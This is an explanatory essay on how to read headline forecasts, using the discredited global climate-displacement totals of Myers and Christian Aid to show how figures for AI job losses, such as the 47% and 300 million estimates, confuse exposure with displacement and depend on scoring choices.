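# What the discredited climate displacement totals teach about forecasts of AI job losses

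## The two kinds of forecast and the terms needed to judge them

Climate displacement is the movement of people forced from their homes by storms, floods, drought, rising seas or other environmental change. Since the 1980s scientists, charities and international agencies have published estimates of how many people it will uproot worldwide. A few of those totals became famous, and migration scholars have since rejected most of them as unsound. Forecasts of how many jobs artificial intelligence will take have a shorter history, but they reach the public in much the same way, as one large figure, sometimes with a date and often separated from its source. A headline number is a total or percentage that circulates without the definitions and conditions published with it.

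Many of the climate totals trace back to Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford, who extrapolated from regions he considered environmentally threatened. In a 1995 paper, Myers predicted 50 million climate refugees by 2010, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. By 2005 he was writing that disrupted rains, drought and rising seas could displace "as many as 200 million people" by 2050, a figure *Forced Migration Review* restated as one person in 45. In 2007 the charity Christian Aid gave a figure of at least 1 billion by 2050. *Climate Migration Is about People, Not Numbers* (Durand-Delacre, Bettini and colleagues, 2021) lists that figure among a dozen collected from reports and articles.

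The best-known AI figure also comes from Oxford. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) used an algorithm to estimate how open 702 occupations were to automation, and found that 47% of US jobs were at risk. In March 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues extended an analysis of American and European work tasks to the whole world, and wrote that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, "could expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" to automation. A newer estimate from J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, reported in November 2026 in Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years*, is that AI could put around 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk worldwide.

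### People at risk and jobs exposed

Suppose 10,000 people live in a river delta that the sea will probably flood by 2050. All 10,000 belong to the at-risk population, meaning everyone who lives where scientists expect a hazard, whether or not they would move. Some will raise their houses, some will leave years earlier for a job in the city, and some will be too poor to go anywhere. If the water makes 900 of them leave home, the displacement is 900.

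Most of the global climate totals count people exposed to climate hazards but are presented as counts of people who will be displaced. Julia Blocher, a migration researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, confirmed in the Migration Policy Institute's podcast interview *One Billion Climate Migrants?* that the usual method is to count the people living in climate-prone areas and project that population forward. Some publishers worded their totals carefully. The Institute for Economics and Peace, for example, described the 1.2 billion people in its 2020 figure as "at risk of displacement".

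For jobs, the equivalent of living in the delta is exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. A bookkeeper with ten equal tasks, four of which AI can handle, has an exposure of 40%, but that is not her chance of losing her job. Her employer may give her more clients, leave the next bookkeeping vacancy empty, or do nothing for years. Job displacement means the loss of work to a technology, which can happen without a dismissal. J.P. Morgan expects much of the adjustment to come from companies not filling roles.

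Even one team's estimates of exposure and loss can differ widely. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 25% of US work hours but would displace 6-7% of jobs (Fortune, 2026). Readers often miss this difference. Three days after the 300 million estimate came out, the human-resources association SHRM told its readers in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) that Goldman's economists predicted 300 million jobs "could be eliminated".

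Climate researchers use "exposure" to count the people or property in the path of a hazard, while in AI research it usually means a share of job tasks. The tasks generally come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks and skills of each occupation. The 47% and 300 million figures both started from O*NET data.

### Stock and flow, gross and net

A stock is the number of people displaced at one moment, and a flow is the number who become displaced over a period. A shelter that took in 900 people during the year and housed 200 on the last night of December had a flow of 900 and a stock of 200.

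Confusing the two can make a bad forecast look accurate. *Climate Change and Human Mobility*, a review for the UN's International Organization for Migration (Beyer and Milan 2023), reports that storms, floods, wildfires, droughts and extreme temperatures caused an average of 21.9 million new displacements within countries each year from 2013 to 2022. Ten such years add up to 219 million, more than Myers expected by 2050, but this doesn't confirm his forecast, because the sum counts a family twice if two storms drove it out and still includes people who have gone home. Myers's figure reads more naturally as a stock, since Forced Migration Review compared it with the entire population of documented refugees and internally displaced people at the time.

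Briggs and Dong's job figures show the same difference. They estimated that 6-7% of jobs would be lost over the whole period in which companies adopt AI, which is a flow. They also expected unemployment to peak about 0.6 percentage points higher, with 1 million more people out of work, which is a stock. Those last two numbers imply a labor force of around 170 million, so 6-7% would be more than 10 million jobs. Both forecasts can be right if most people who lose their jobs find new work before the next group loses theirs.

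Gross loss is the number of jobs that disappear, and net loss is that number minus the jobs created. If a town's call center closes with 300 staff and a warehouse opens with 250, the gross loss is 300 and the net loss is 50. Both figures are valid, but they are useful to different people. A mayor worried about the tax base wants the net figure, while the gross figure is more useful to the call center workers, since the warehouse may not hire them.

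The 300 million is a gross figure. Hatzius and colleagues pointed out in the same summary that new jobs have historically offset displacement by automation, but they subtracted nothing for it. *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports a McKinsey prediction from September 2026 that about 11 million US workers may need to change jobs within a decade because of AI. The article's wording makes it fairly clear that this figure is also gross, since it counts people who change jobs, not people left without one. Migration has offsets too. Beyer and Milan note that rebuilding after a disaster, or building defenses against the next one, can create local jobs and draw people in, so a dangerous place may lose residents and still grow.

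### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen. A projection is a statement of what follows from stated assumptions, and a scenario is one set of such assumptions. "It will rain tomorrow" is a forecast, and "if the storm keeps its present course, it will reach the coast by noon" is a projection. Usage varies. Beyer and Milan, for instance, use "forecast" as an umbrella term and "prediction" for the unconditional kind. Whichever terms are used, it matters whether a claim depends on assumptions and whether people still mention them when they repeat it.

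The World Bank's Groundswell model projects that an average of 78 million, 125 million or 170 million people in six world regions will move within their own countries by 2050 because of climate change, depending on the scenario for greenhouse gas emissions and economic development. Anyone who quotes only the 170 million has chosen one scenario, probably without saying so.

J.P. Morgan's 24 million also depends on companies devoting half of their potential AI spending to replacing work they would otherwise employ people to do, and on AI doing that work at about half the cost. The bank thought it more likely that AI would change what people do at work. Goldman Sachs calls its 6-7% a baseline and gives a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions.

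The 47% is harder to classify. Five years after the original paper, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They had estimated what computers could technically take over, without giving a date. The figure therefore measures exposure, and no observation in 2020 or 2030 could prove it right or wrong as a forecast of job losses.

### Attribution and the counterfactual

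Attribution means assigning an observed move, or an observed job loss, to a cause. Beyer and Milan describe it as "typically difficult to impossible" for any one migrant. A woman who leaves her village after two failed harvests may also be in debt and have a brother who has found work in the capital. It is similarly hard to tell whether AI caused the job losses when a software company dismisses fifty people after interest rates rise, a big customer leaves and the engineers start using AI to write code.

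One way around this is to accept the cause that someone reports. A stated-cause count is the number of events that someone attributed to a given cause, such as layoffs that employers blamed on AI. These counts can be useful if people don't read too much into them. The disaster figures above, for example, sort displacements by the flood or storm that triggered them. The Climate and Migration Coalition's *Climate refugees* recommends these figures but warns that they are not counts of climate refugees. Some of those storms would have happened without climate change.

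That "anyway" is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause under study. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it. The Groundswell modelers ran their simulations with and without climate change and attributed the difference in migration to climate change. This method can produce small estimates as well as large ones. In another model that Beyer and Milan review, of moves between countries, climate change adds only about 75,000 migrants worldwide in 2100.

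Labor economists more often look for a comparison group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This does not mean that 16% of these workers lost their jobs, because a relative decline can combine a fall in one group with growth in the other. Results also depend on who is in the comparison. In the investment firm Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations by how much people actually used AI in them and detected no effect on employment, though wage growth was lower in the high-use occupations.

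### Why the two can be compared

The comparison is an inference from reading the two literatures side by side; neither group of researchers has argued it at length. It rests first on arithmetic. Both kinds of headline number multiply a population by a threat: people by the share living in danger zones, or jobs by the share that AI could do. A displacement figure needs another factor:

displaced = population × share at risk × share of those at risk whom the threat actually displaces

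In the delta, the last term was 900 out of 10,000, or 9%. Leaving it out amounts to setting it at 100%.

Both outcomes also have many causes. Migration researchers now agree that people move for a mix of economic, social, political and environmental reasons, including climate. Frey and Osborne similarly cautioned in 2013 that the extent and pace of job automation would depend on factors they had left out.

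In both fields, governments wanted numbers before anyone had good data. Beyer and Milan describe strong demand for quantitative evidence on climate and migration, and add that climate hazards can be projected far better than people's responses to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that evidence on AI and jobs has "struggled to keep pace" with the technology, and *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap*, from the AI company Cohere, makes much the same complaint. The 47% estimate came early and filled that gap. In its submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, Oxford credits the estimate with having "rekindled a worldwide debate about automation". Osborne and Frey themselves conceded that policymakers struggled to make sense of it once other studies produced estimates of 14% and 9%.

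The analogy needs care because sea level rises slowly and physicists model it fairly well, whereas AI can change a great deal within a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a standard programming test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. An exposure score from 2023 may therefore be too low, but forecasts may still overestimate how much job loss results from exposure.

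"Discredited" applies only to the global climate totals. Durand-Delacre and colleagues say explicitly that, in criticizing the numbers, they do not deny that climate change affects where and how people move, and weather already displaces more than twice as many people each year as conflict does. Likewise, a badly built job-loss figure is not evidence that the losses will be small. Osborne and Frey point out that farming employed over 40% of the US workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. A forecast in 1900 that 40% of jobs were "at risk" would have sounded alarmist, but it would have been about right over the following century.

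### Questions to put to a headline number

1. What does the total count? It may be people or jobs at risk, or people or jobs actually displaced, and it may be a stock or a flow over some number of years.
2. If it is a jobs figure, who decided which jobs were exposed, and what could AI do at the time?
3. How did the forecaster get from exposed jobs to lost ones, and did they subtract new jobs?
4. If the number is a sum of reported losses, who named the cause, and did they have a reason to prefer that one?
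5. What would have happened anyway, and what comparison stands in for it?
6. Where did the number first appear, and which of its original conditions have later writers dropped?
7. If the date has passed, what happened, and did the people who quoted the number correct it?
8. Did the forecaster name an outcome, a deadline and a source of data that could prove the forecast wrong?

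## Taking a total apart, with the climate figures as the example

The quickest way to learn what a headline number counts is to find the earliest publication that contains it, list the parts its author added together, and check where each part came from. The climate totals suit this exercise because there are few of them and most lead back to Norman Myers. A 2011 UK government report traced most of the existing estimates to Myers's work, which had gained no new methodology over the years, according to *Unpacking Sanders’ ‘Climate Refugee’ Statistic*, a 2019 FactCheck.org article.

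### The counts Myers started from

Writers were already using the phrase "environmental refugee" in the 1970s, but it became common after Essam El-Hinnawi wrote a policy paper on the subject for the UN Environment Programme in 1985. El-Hinnawi defined environmental refugees as people forced from their homes, temporarily or permanently, by a marked environmental disruption, natural or man-made, that threatened their lives or badly lowered their quality of life. This covers both a family that spends a month in a school gym after an earthquake and a farmer who gives up on exhausted soil after twenty years. *Environmental Change and Forced Migration*, Morrissey's 2009 review for Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre, explains that El-Hinnawi recognized how different such cases are and sorted displaced people into types.

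Counting people under the definition requires deciding how severe a disruption must be and how long a person must stay away. The figure of 30 million credited to El-Hinnawi came without the rules or the calculation needed to reproduce it.

In 1988 Jodi Jacobson of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington, tried to apply El-Hinnawi's definition and arrived at a world total of 10 million. Morrissey traces this number to the drought that struck the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, in the early to mid-1980s. Jacobson had written that by March 1985 an estimated 10 million people had abandoned their homes in search of food. The world total was therefore an estimate for one drought at one moment. Some of those people had probably gone home by 1988, and the figure left out people uprooted by floods in Asia. The first error would make the total too high and the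 second too low, and nobody knows which is bigger. El-Hinnawi's number, from three years earlier, was three times as large, but the drop to 10 million doesn't mean that the environment had improved.

Jacobson also argued that the rising number of environmental refugees was the best available measure of changes in the earth's physical condition. But she had counted people as environmental refugees because she already believed the environment had made them move, so the count couldn't be independent evidence of environmental damage.

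### Myers's 25 million for 1995

By 1992 Myers was suggesting that the true number might be as high as 25 million because, he argued, governments took little account of such people. From 1995 on, he gave 25 million as a minimum. His *Environmental Refugees*, a paper for a 2005 meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Prague, lists the parts of the total.

| Where | Millions | What Myers based it on |
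|---|---|---|
| The Sahel | 5 | Half of the 10 million people who had fled recent droughts; the other half had gone home |
| Horn of Africa, including Sudan | 4 | Part of 11 million refugees of all types |
| Rest of sub-Saharan Africa | 7 | People who had to migrate to get relief food |
| China | 6 | Part of 120 million internal migrants |
| Mexico | 2 | 1 million new cases a year, less those who settled in cities or went home |
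| Dams and other public works | 1 | People still living like refugees, out of 10 million displaced each year |

The parts add up to 25 million. A reader who overlooks the Horn of Africa, which gets only half a sentence, will arrive at 21 million instead, so it helps to check for missed parts before accusing a forecaster of bad arithmetic. The sum here is correct, but there is a problem with how Myers decided whom to count.

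Myers wrote that at least 6 million of China's 120 million internal migrants, or 5%, "deserve to be regarded as environmental refugees", because they had to leave their farms for lack of land after decades of population growth. He cited no survey of why they had moved and gave no rule for choosing 5%. The world total would have been 31 million if he had chosen 10%, and about 20 million if he had chosen 1%. His reason is also odd, because a family whose plot is too small to divide among three sons is short of land even if nothing has happened to the land itself.

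The other parts depend on similar judgments. Myers attributed 4 million of the Horn's 11 million refugees to the environment without explaining the split, though the region had several wars. He counted all 7 million people who had moved elsewhere in Africa to get relief food, yet later warned that recurrent famines "cannot all be blamed on drought". His Sahel entry of 5 million starts from 10 million people who had fled drought, which is also Jacobson's figure. If it's the same 10 million, Myers halved the number she had published. Near the end of the paper, he gives the Sahel only 4 million environmental refugees. The lower figure concerns desertification, so the two may be reconcilable, but Myers didn't explain the difference.

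Myers's definition made generous counting easier. It described environmental refugees as people who could no longer make a secure living because of drought, soil erosion, deforestation and the like, "together with associated problems of population pressures and profound poverty", so almost any poor person who leaves worn-out land could qualify. Myers conceded that environmental refugees are sometimes hard to tell from economic ones, but added that the distinction matters little to the migrants themselves. That's probably true, and someone handing out food can ignore the distinction too, but a total of environmental refugees depends on it.

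Myers called the result "cautious and conservative", pointing out that severe desertification threatened 135 million people in developing countries and that 550 million were chronically short of water. Those figures count people at risk, so they are a reason to suspect that he missed some people, but we can't tell from them how many.

### Doubling it for 2010

The figure of 50 million by 2010 comes from a single doubling. Myers wrote that the 1995 total of 25 million "could well double between 1995 and 2010". He cited the growing number of poor people pressing on overloaded land as support, but gave no calculation.

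For the number of environmental refugees to double from 25 million to 50 million in 15 years, as Myers forecast, it had to grow by nearly 5% a year. That is more than four times as fast as the world's population, which was growing by about 1.1% a year according to *The numbers game*, an article in Forced Migration Review by Oli Brown of the International Institute for Sustainable Development. This could happen if land were failing quickly in the poorest regions, where populations also grow faster than average, but Myers would have had to show it, region by region. Doubling the 25 million also doubled any error in it. If China's 6 million had been 1 million, the forecast for 2010 would have been 10 million lower.

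In October 2005 an institute of the UN University also warned of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. The number and target year match the earlier forecast, so this may not have been a separate estimate.

### The figure for 2050

Myers's first long-range total, in 1993, was 150 million. FactCheck.org describes it as a loose tally of people whom rising seas might affect in Bangladesh, India, Egypt, China and elsewhere, plus 50 million for expected food shortages. In a 2002 paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, Myers gave newer figures for the people at risk from the sea: 26 million in Bangladesh, 12 million in Egypt, 73 million in China, 20 million in India and 31 million elsewhere, including small island states. These add up to 162 million. At least another 50 million at risk from drought and other disruption brought the total to 212 million, which people usually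 quote as 200 million.

Between versions, the food and drought part of the total stayed at 50 million, while the sea-level part grew from about 100 million to 162 million. China accounted for 45% of the 162 million. A test of the total should therefore begin with the Chinese coast, where an error of a third would change it more than leaving out Egypt and half of India together.

An error of that kind would still be small compared with the effect of assuming that everyone at risk leaves. Myers multiplied the first two terms of the formula from the previous section, using projected populations, and treated the third, the share of those at risk who have to leave, as 100%. If a quarter of the 212 million left, the total would be 53 million, and if one in ten left, it would be 21 million. Both shares are only illustrations, and Myers had no estimate of the actual share.

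The share is probably well below 100%. Durand-Delacre and colleagues list the early objections that Myers assumed migration rises in a straight line with environmental damage, did not study how the damage causes migration, and ignored how people can adapt where they live. Villagers can raise their houses or plant rice that tolerates salt, and a government can build a sea wall. Moving also costs money, and Brown (2008) points out in *Migration and Climate Change*, a longer report for the International Organization for Migration, that the people most vulnerable to climate change aren't necessarily the most likely to migrate.

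Brown also quotes a projection by Nicholls and Lowe, who study the effects of sea-level rise, that rising seas would flood an extra 10 to 25 million people a year by the 2050s, depending on emissions. That is between a sixteenth and a sixth of the 162 million, and most people return after a flood. The two numbers measure different things, and land that the sea covers permanently will lose all its residents, however many people the yearly floods affect. But the gap gives some idea of how much larger the number of people living in danger can be than the number harmed in a given year.

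None of this proves that 200 million is too high. Some people will leave before the water arrives, so a flood model would not count them, and drought might move more than 50 million. Morrissey notes that the political scientist Astri Suhrke, who criticized the idea that migration has a single cause, also thought the lack of data was no reason to dismiss environmental migration. She argued for more research, which is reasonable when a total depends on an unknown factor.

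### What Myers admitted

Myers presented his 1993 paper, *Environmental refugees in a globally warmed world*, as "a preliminary analysis" and "a first attempt", and he called the figure of 150 million rough. But he also asked readers to picture "150 million destitutes abandoning their homelands", in a passage that the magazine Geographical quoted in 2020. So the step from people at risk to people on the move was already in the original paper.

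By 2005 the wording had become looser. Myers wrote that when global warming takes hold, as many as 200 million people could be "overtaken by" failing monsoons, droughts and floods. The sentence gives no date, and people overtaken by a drought do not necessarily leave home. Brown's *The numbers game* quotes the sentence with "[displaced]" in place of "overtaken". Given the title of Myers's paper, this is a fair reading of what he meant, but it removes the one ambiguity that might have made a reader ask what the figure counted.

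Myers's best-known admission is that his estimate required "heroic extrapolations". The phrase isn't in the 2005 paper but comes from Brown, who reports Myers as saying it. Brown adds that he intends no criticism, because nobody knows with any certainty how climate change will affect where people live. That is generous and fair to Myers, who worked with the data available. Still, "heroic" conveys only that the uncertainty is large, whereas a range, say from 20 million to 200 million, would have shown how large.

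### Christian Aid's billion

Christian Aid's *Human tide*, published in May 2007, predicts that 1 billion people will be forced from their homes between then and 2050, five times Myers's total. It lists the parts of that figure and the basis for each, mostly in its endnotes.

| Cause | How the charity got the number | Millions by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Dams, mines and other development projects | 15 million a year for 43 years | 645 |
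| Climate change | Interview with Norman Myers | 250 |
| Conflict and human rights abuses | About 1 million a year | 50 |
| Natural disasters | About 1 million a year | 50 |
| Refugees accepted by other countries | The charity's own assumption | 5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the billion, 645 million people, would be displaced by dams, mines, roads and plantations, and a quarter by climate change. Yet the press release, which the UN's ReliefWeb service republished as *World facing worst migration crisis*, opened by saying that a billion people would lose their homes "as the effects of climate change deepen" the crisis. *Human tide* did link climate change to displacement by development projects in places, for example by expecting demand for biofuels to push farmers off their land. But it projected the 645 million by assuming that such displacement would continue at its current rate, so climate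 change played no part in that calculation.

The parts add up to exactly 1,000 million, but only because two of them were rounded up. The charity multiplied the 15 million a year by 43, the number of years from 2007 to 2050. Conflict and disasters, at 1 million a year each, come to 43 million each over the same period, but the table lists 50 million for each. Using 43 million for both brings the total to 986 million. The difference is trivial, but it means the parts don't quite support the "at least 1 billion" in the press release.

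The 15 million a year adds much more uncertainty, and the endnotes cite only a March 2007 interview with the resettlement expert Michael Cernea for it. Myers put displacement by public works at 10 million a year, which would reduce the development part to 430 million and the total to about 785 million. Myers also counted only 1 million of these people, those who had never properly resettled, whereas the charity counted everyone who would have to move in four decades.

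*Human tide* also gives a separate figure for the people displaced at any one time, 163 million, of whom 105 million are displaced by development projects. If 15 million people join that second group each year and its size stays around 105 million, they must resettle or go home after about seven years on average, so 645 million of them would never be displaced at once. The billion is a running count of people who will have to move at some point, and a reader who pictures a billion people in camps in 2050 has mistaken a flow for a stock.

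Some of the parts are probably too low. The charity defended 1 million a year for conflict as conservative, but its own endnote mentions that the 34-day war in Lebanon in 2006 displaced more than a million people. It also assumed 1 million a year for disasters, while Beyer and Milan reported a yearly average of 21.9 million for the decade to 2022. Many of those were short evacuations, which the charity may not have meant to count, but it didn't say how long someone had to be away. It's also unclear how it separated disaster victims from the 250 million whom climate change would displace through "floods, droughts, famines and hurricanes", since a family that loses its house to a hurricane in 2030 could belong to either group.

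The 250 million figure has the weakest support. Christian Aid wrote that existing estimates of climate displacement were more than a decade old and "widely disputed", then used a raised version of one of them. According to the endnote, which cites an interview on 14 March 2007, Myers had estimated 150 to 200 million in 1995 and now believed the true figure would be closer to 250 million. So 50 million people, as many as the charity expected conflict to displace in the whole period, entered the total because Myers had changed his mind. He may have had good reasons, but the endnote doesn't give them.

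### Signs of a weak total

Large round numbers are often the first hint that a total has little method behind it. Durand-Delacre and colleagues note that the climate totals are rounded to the nearest ten or hundred million, and take this as an indication of how crude the methods were. But Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million jobs is just as round, and it has a published derivation that a critic can dispute line by line. A better test is whether an outsider could reproduce the total from what the author published, and nobody could do that for the climate total of 250 million.

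Mixed causes are harder to see, and a wide range can hide them. *Exploring the Climate Change, Migration and Conflict Nexus*, a review article, reports that estimates of the people whom climate change may displace by 2050 run from 50 million to 1 billion. The low end is Jacobson's count of people at risk from a one-meter rise in sea level, and the high end is Christian Aid's total, which includes people displaced by dams. Because the two ends count different things, the range doesn't reflect ordinary scientific uncertainty, and the truth may lie outside it. A range of AI job losses could go wrong in the same way if its low end counted dismissals that employers blamed on AI and its high end counted every job with some exposed tasks.

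Totals that borrow from one another make the evidence look stronger than it is. Of the dozen climate totals that Durand-Delacre and colleagues compiled, two are Myers's own and another five rest on his work, including one from the charity CARE's Danish branch that cites Christian Aid's interview with him. If his work is wrong, all seven lose their support. Two more come from a 2017 study by Geisler and Currens, which gave 1.4 billion climate migrants by 2060, a number that originated in a count of people exposed to rising seas. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a campaign group, cited the study the same year for "millions or even billions" of climate refugees.

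Job forecasts also share data. Frey and Osborne's 47% and the Goldman Sachs figure both began with O*NET. The methods differ, so neither is a copy of the other, but an error in how O*NET describes jobs could affect both. Agreement between two such forecasts is weaker support than agreement between forecasts with separate data.

Lastly, a total can be too high because its parts overlap. Suppose a report says that AI will eliminate 40,000 jobs in customer service and 30,000 in banking, and a newspaper announces a total of 70,000. If both figures include the same 12,000 bank call center jobs, the right total is 58,000. A reader can check for this in a few minutes if the forecaster published the original tables.

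## Checking how jobs were scored as exposed to AI

Just as a critic can check Myers's total region by region, a critic can check a total of jobs exposed to AI occupation by occupation. Each occupation is counted or left out because of a score that a person or a machine gave it. Those scores need checking before anyone asks how many of the exposed jobs will disappear.

### From a list of tasks to a total

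Most current scores are calculated the same way. A researcher takes each occupation's tasks from O*NET and rates them, or has an AI model rate them, by how much AI could speed them up. The researcher then averages the ratings within each occupation, usually giving more weight to tasks that take more time or are central to the job, and picks a cut-off. The headline number is the number of people employed in occupations above the cut-off.

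Suppose 10,000 insurance clerks spend 50% of their time typing in claims, 30% looking things up in the company's own records and 20% sorting paper mail. On the most widely used scale, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If the three tasks score 1, 0.5 and 0, the clerks' exposure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

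With a cut-off of 0.5, all 10,000 clerks count as exposed, including any who sort mail all day. If the researcher gave no credit for tasks that need extra software, the score would be exactly 0.5, which isn't above the cut-off, and all 10,000 would drop out of the total. Some forecasters skip the cut-off and add up the fractions, which counts the clerks as the equivalent of 6,500 full-time jobs. Goldman Sachs's 300 million is a figure of that kind.

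In effect, the cut-off is like the line on a flood map, since everyone on the wrong side of it is counted as at risk, whatever happens to them later. But exposure to AI is harder to measure than elevation. Two surveyors will get nearly the same height above sea level for a village, but no instrument measures how exposed a bookkeeper is. A total for AI job losses can therefore be wrong about who is at risk, as well as about how many of them will lose their jobs.

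### Frey and Osborne's 70 labels

The 47% came from a cruder procedure, which *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) describes in stages. At an Oxford workshop in early 2013, Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of a given job if enough data were available. They kept the 70 occupations whose answers they felt surest of, and labelled 37 automatable and 33 not. The experts worked from O*NET's job descriptions, a method Frey and Osborne called "eyeballing".

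To extend these labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings of things machines did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, estimated how these ratings were related to the 70 labels and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne called every occupation at 0.7 or above "high risk", and those occupations employed 47% of US workers.

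The classifier's probability decided whether an occupation counted towards the total, even where the experts had already labelled it. The think tank American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists all 70 labels beside the probabilities, and in six cases the probability falls on the opposite side of one-half from the label. The experts had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the classifier gave them 0.94, the same as accountants, so their jobs were counted in the 47%. Hunters and trappers, also labelled not automatable, were counted at 0.77. Seven of the 37 occupations labelled automatable were left out because their probabilities fell below the cut-off, including bus drivers at 0.67 and delivery drivers at 0.69.

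Some disagreement is normal, because a classifier that reproduced every label would probably have memorized its examples instead of finding a pattern in them. But Frey and Osborne were most confident about these occupations, so a classifier that reverses some of their labels deserves less trust on the other 632.

Coelli and Borland found another sign of trouble in the dexterity ratings. Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet jobs that needed more of it received higher probabilities of automation. This is probably because such jobs tend to need little originality or persuasion, which raised their probabilities in the classifier. Coelli and Borland also objected to labelling accountants and auditors as automatable, because their work includes interpreting records and interviewing staff. They expected AI to remain incapable of interpretation, which now looks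 wrong, although the experts who assigned the labels in 2013 are unlikely to have been thinking of chatbots.

The choice of cut-off mattered at least as much as the labels, and nothing in the method makes 0.7 the right one. Coelli and Borland recomputed the total without the self-employed and got 48% with a cut-off of 0.7, 64% with 0.5 and 31% with 0.9.

### Rating each worker's job

In a 2016 study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn found that only 9% of US jobs were at risk. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and used an OECD survey in which workers report what they do in their jobs. They estimated how the reported tasks were related to the probabilities, then used that relationship to predict a probability for each worker.

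The usual explanation for the gap is that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper enters invoices all day, while another spends most of the week advising clients. A method that gives both the same score will count the second as automatable because of the first. Few jobs consist entirely of automatable tasks, so scoring jobs individually gives a lower total.

Coelli and Borland agree that jobs differ within an occupation, but they think most of the gap between the 47% and 9% estimates arises because the survey data sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and covers a limited set of tasks, so it misses many differences between occupations. Suppose one group combines two equally large occupations, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15. Scored separately, half the workers in the group are above 0.7. If the survey data doesn't separate them, everyone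 gets about 0.55 and nobody is above 0.7. If that is what happened, 9% is too low, though Coelli and Borland also consider 47% too high. The American Action Forum reports that the accounting firm PwC later combined the same survey with Frey and Osborne's data and got 38%, so scoring individual workers instead of occupations does not settle which estimate is right.

### The 2023 scale

The scale in the insurance example comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper led by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For each task, they asked whether access to a large language model, the type of AI that ChatGPT runs on, would at least halve the time needed without making the result worse. They labeled a task E0 if the answer was no, E1 if ChatGPT alone would be enough, and E2 if it would take additional software that someone could build on the model.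 They admitted that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

The best-known results in "GPTs are GPTs" give half credit to E2 tasks, which a language model could help people do in half the time only if additional software were built on it. By that measure, about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half exposed. When E2 tasks got no credit, human ratings put the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed at only 3%. With full credit, the share rose to as much as 49%. The paper did not predict when any of this would happen, and its measure did not separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help people do.

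The ratings came from GPT-4 and from human raters. The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that this group did not represent a diverse range of occupations. The human raters often judged a general activity without knowing whose job it belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both an online merchant who emails a confirmation and a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window.

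GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 81% of the E1 labels, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, mostly by both withholding the label, because each side gave it to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between the two sets of E1 ratings was just 0.22. Agreement was higher on broader measures that include E2, and higher still when ratings were averaged over whole occupations, so the scores are safer for comparing occupations than for judging a particular task.

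How much credit to give E2 is still the scoring choice that matters most. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer AI models rate the O*NET tasks again, with news reports and research abstracts to consult, and then varied the credit given to E2. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | The seven models' ratings |
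|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Three-quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The same 2023 ratings can yield 5.5 million exposed workers or more than thirteen times as many, depending on how much credit goes to tasks that depend on software not yet built. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much that software should count today. A forecaster can still give a reason for the choice. An estimate of job losses for next year should give these tasks little credit, and one for 2040 should probably give them most of it.

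### When a different model does the rating

GPT-4's ratings became the basis for most later studies of AI and jobs, which raises the question of what another model would have said. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, ran the 2023 rubric again with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, on identical tasks, and compared the results with the original ratings. The average share of a job's tasks that counted as exposed ran from 14% to 51%. The share of occupations at high risk ran from 3% to 51%, Michelle Yin told Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

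These two ranges are easy to confuse, and Yin probably did so in an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). The piece gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", but the working paper gives that range for mean exposure. The difference matters because mean exposure can easily be 14% when only 3% of occupations are at high risk.

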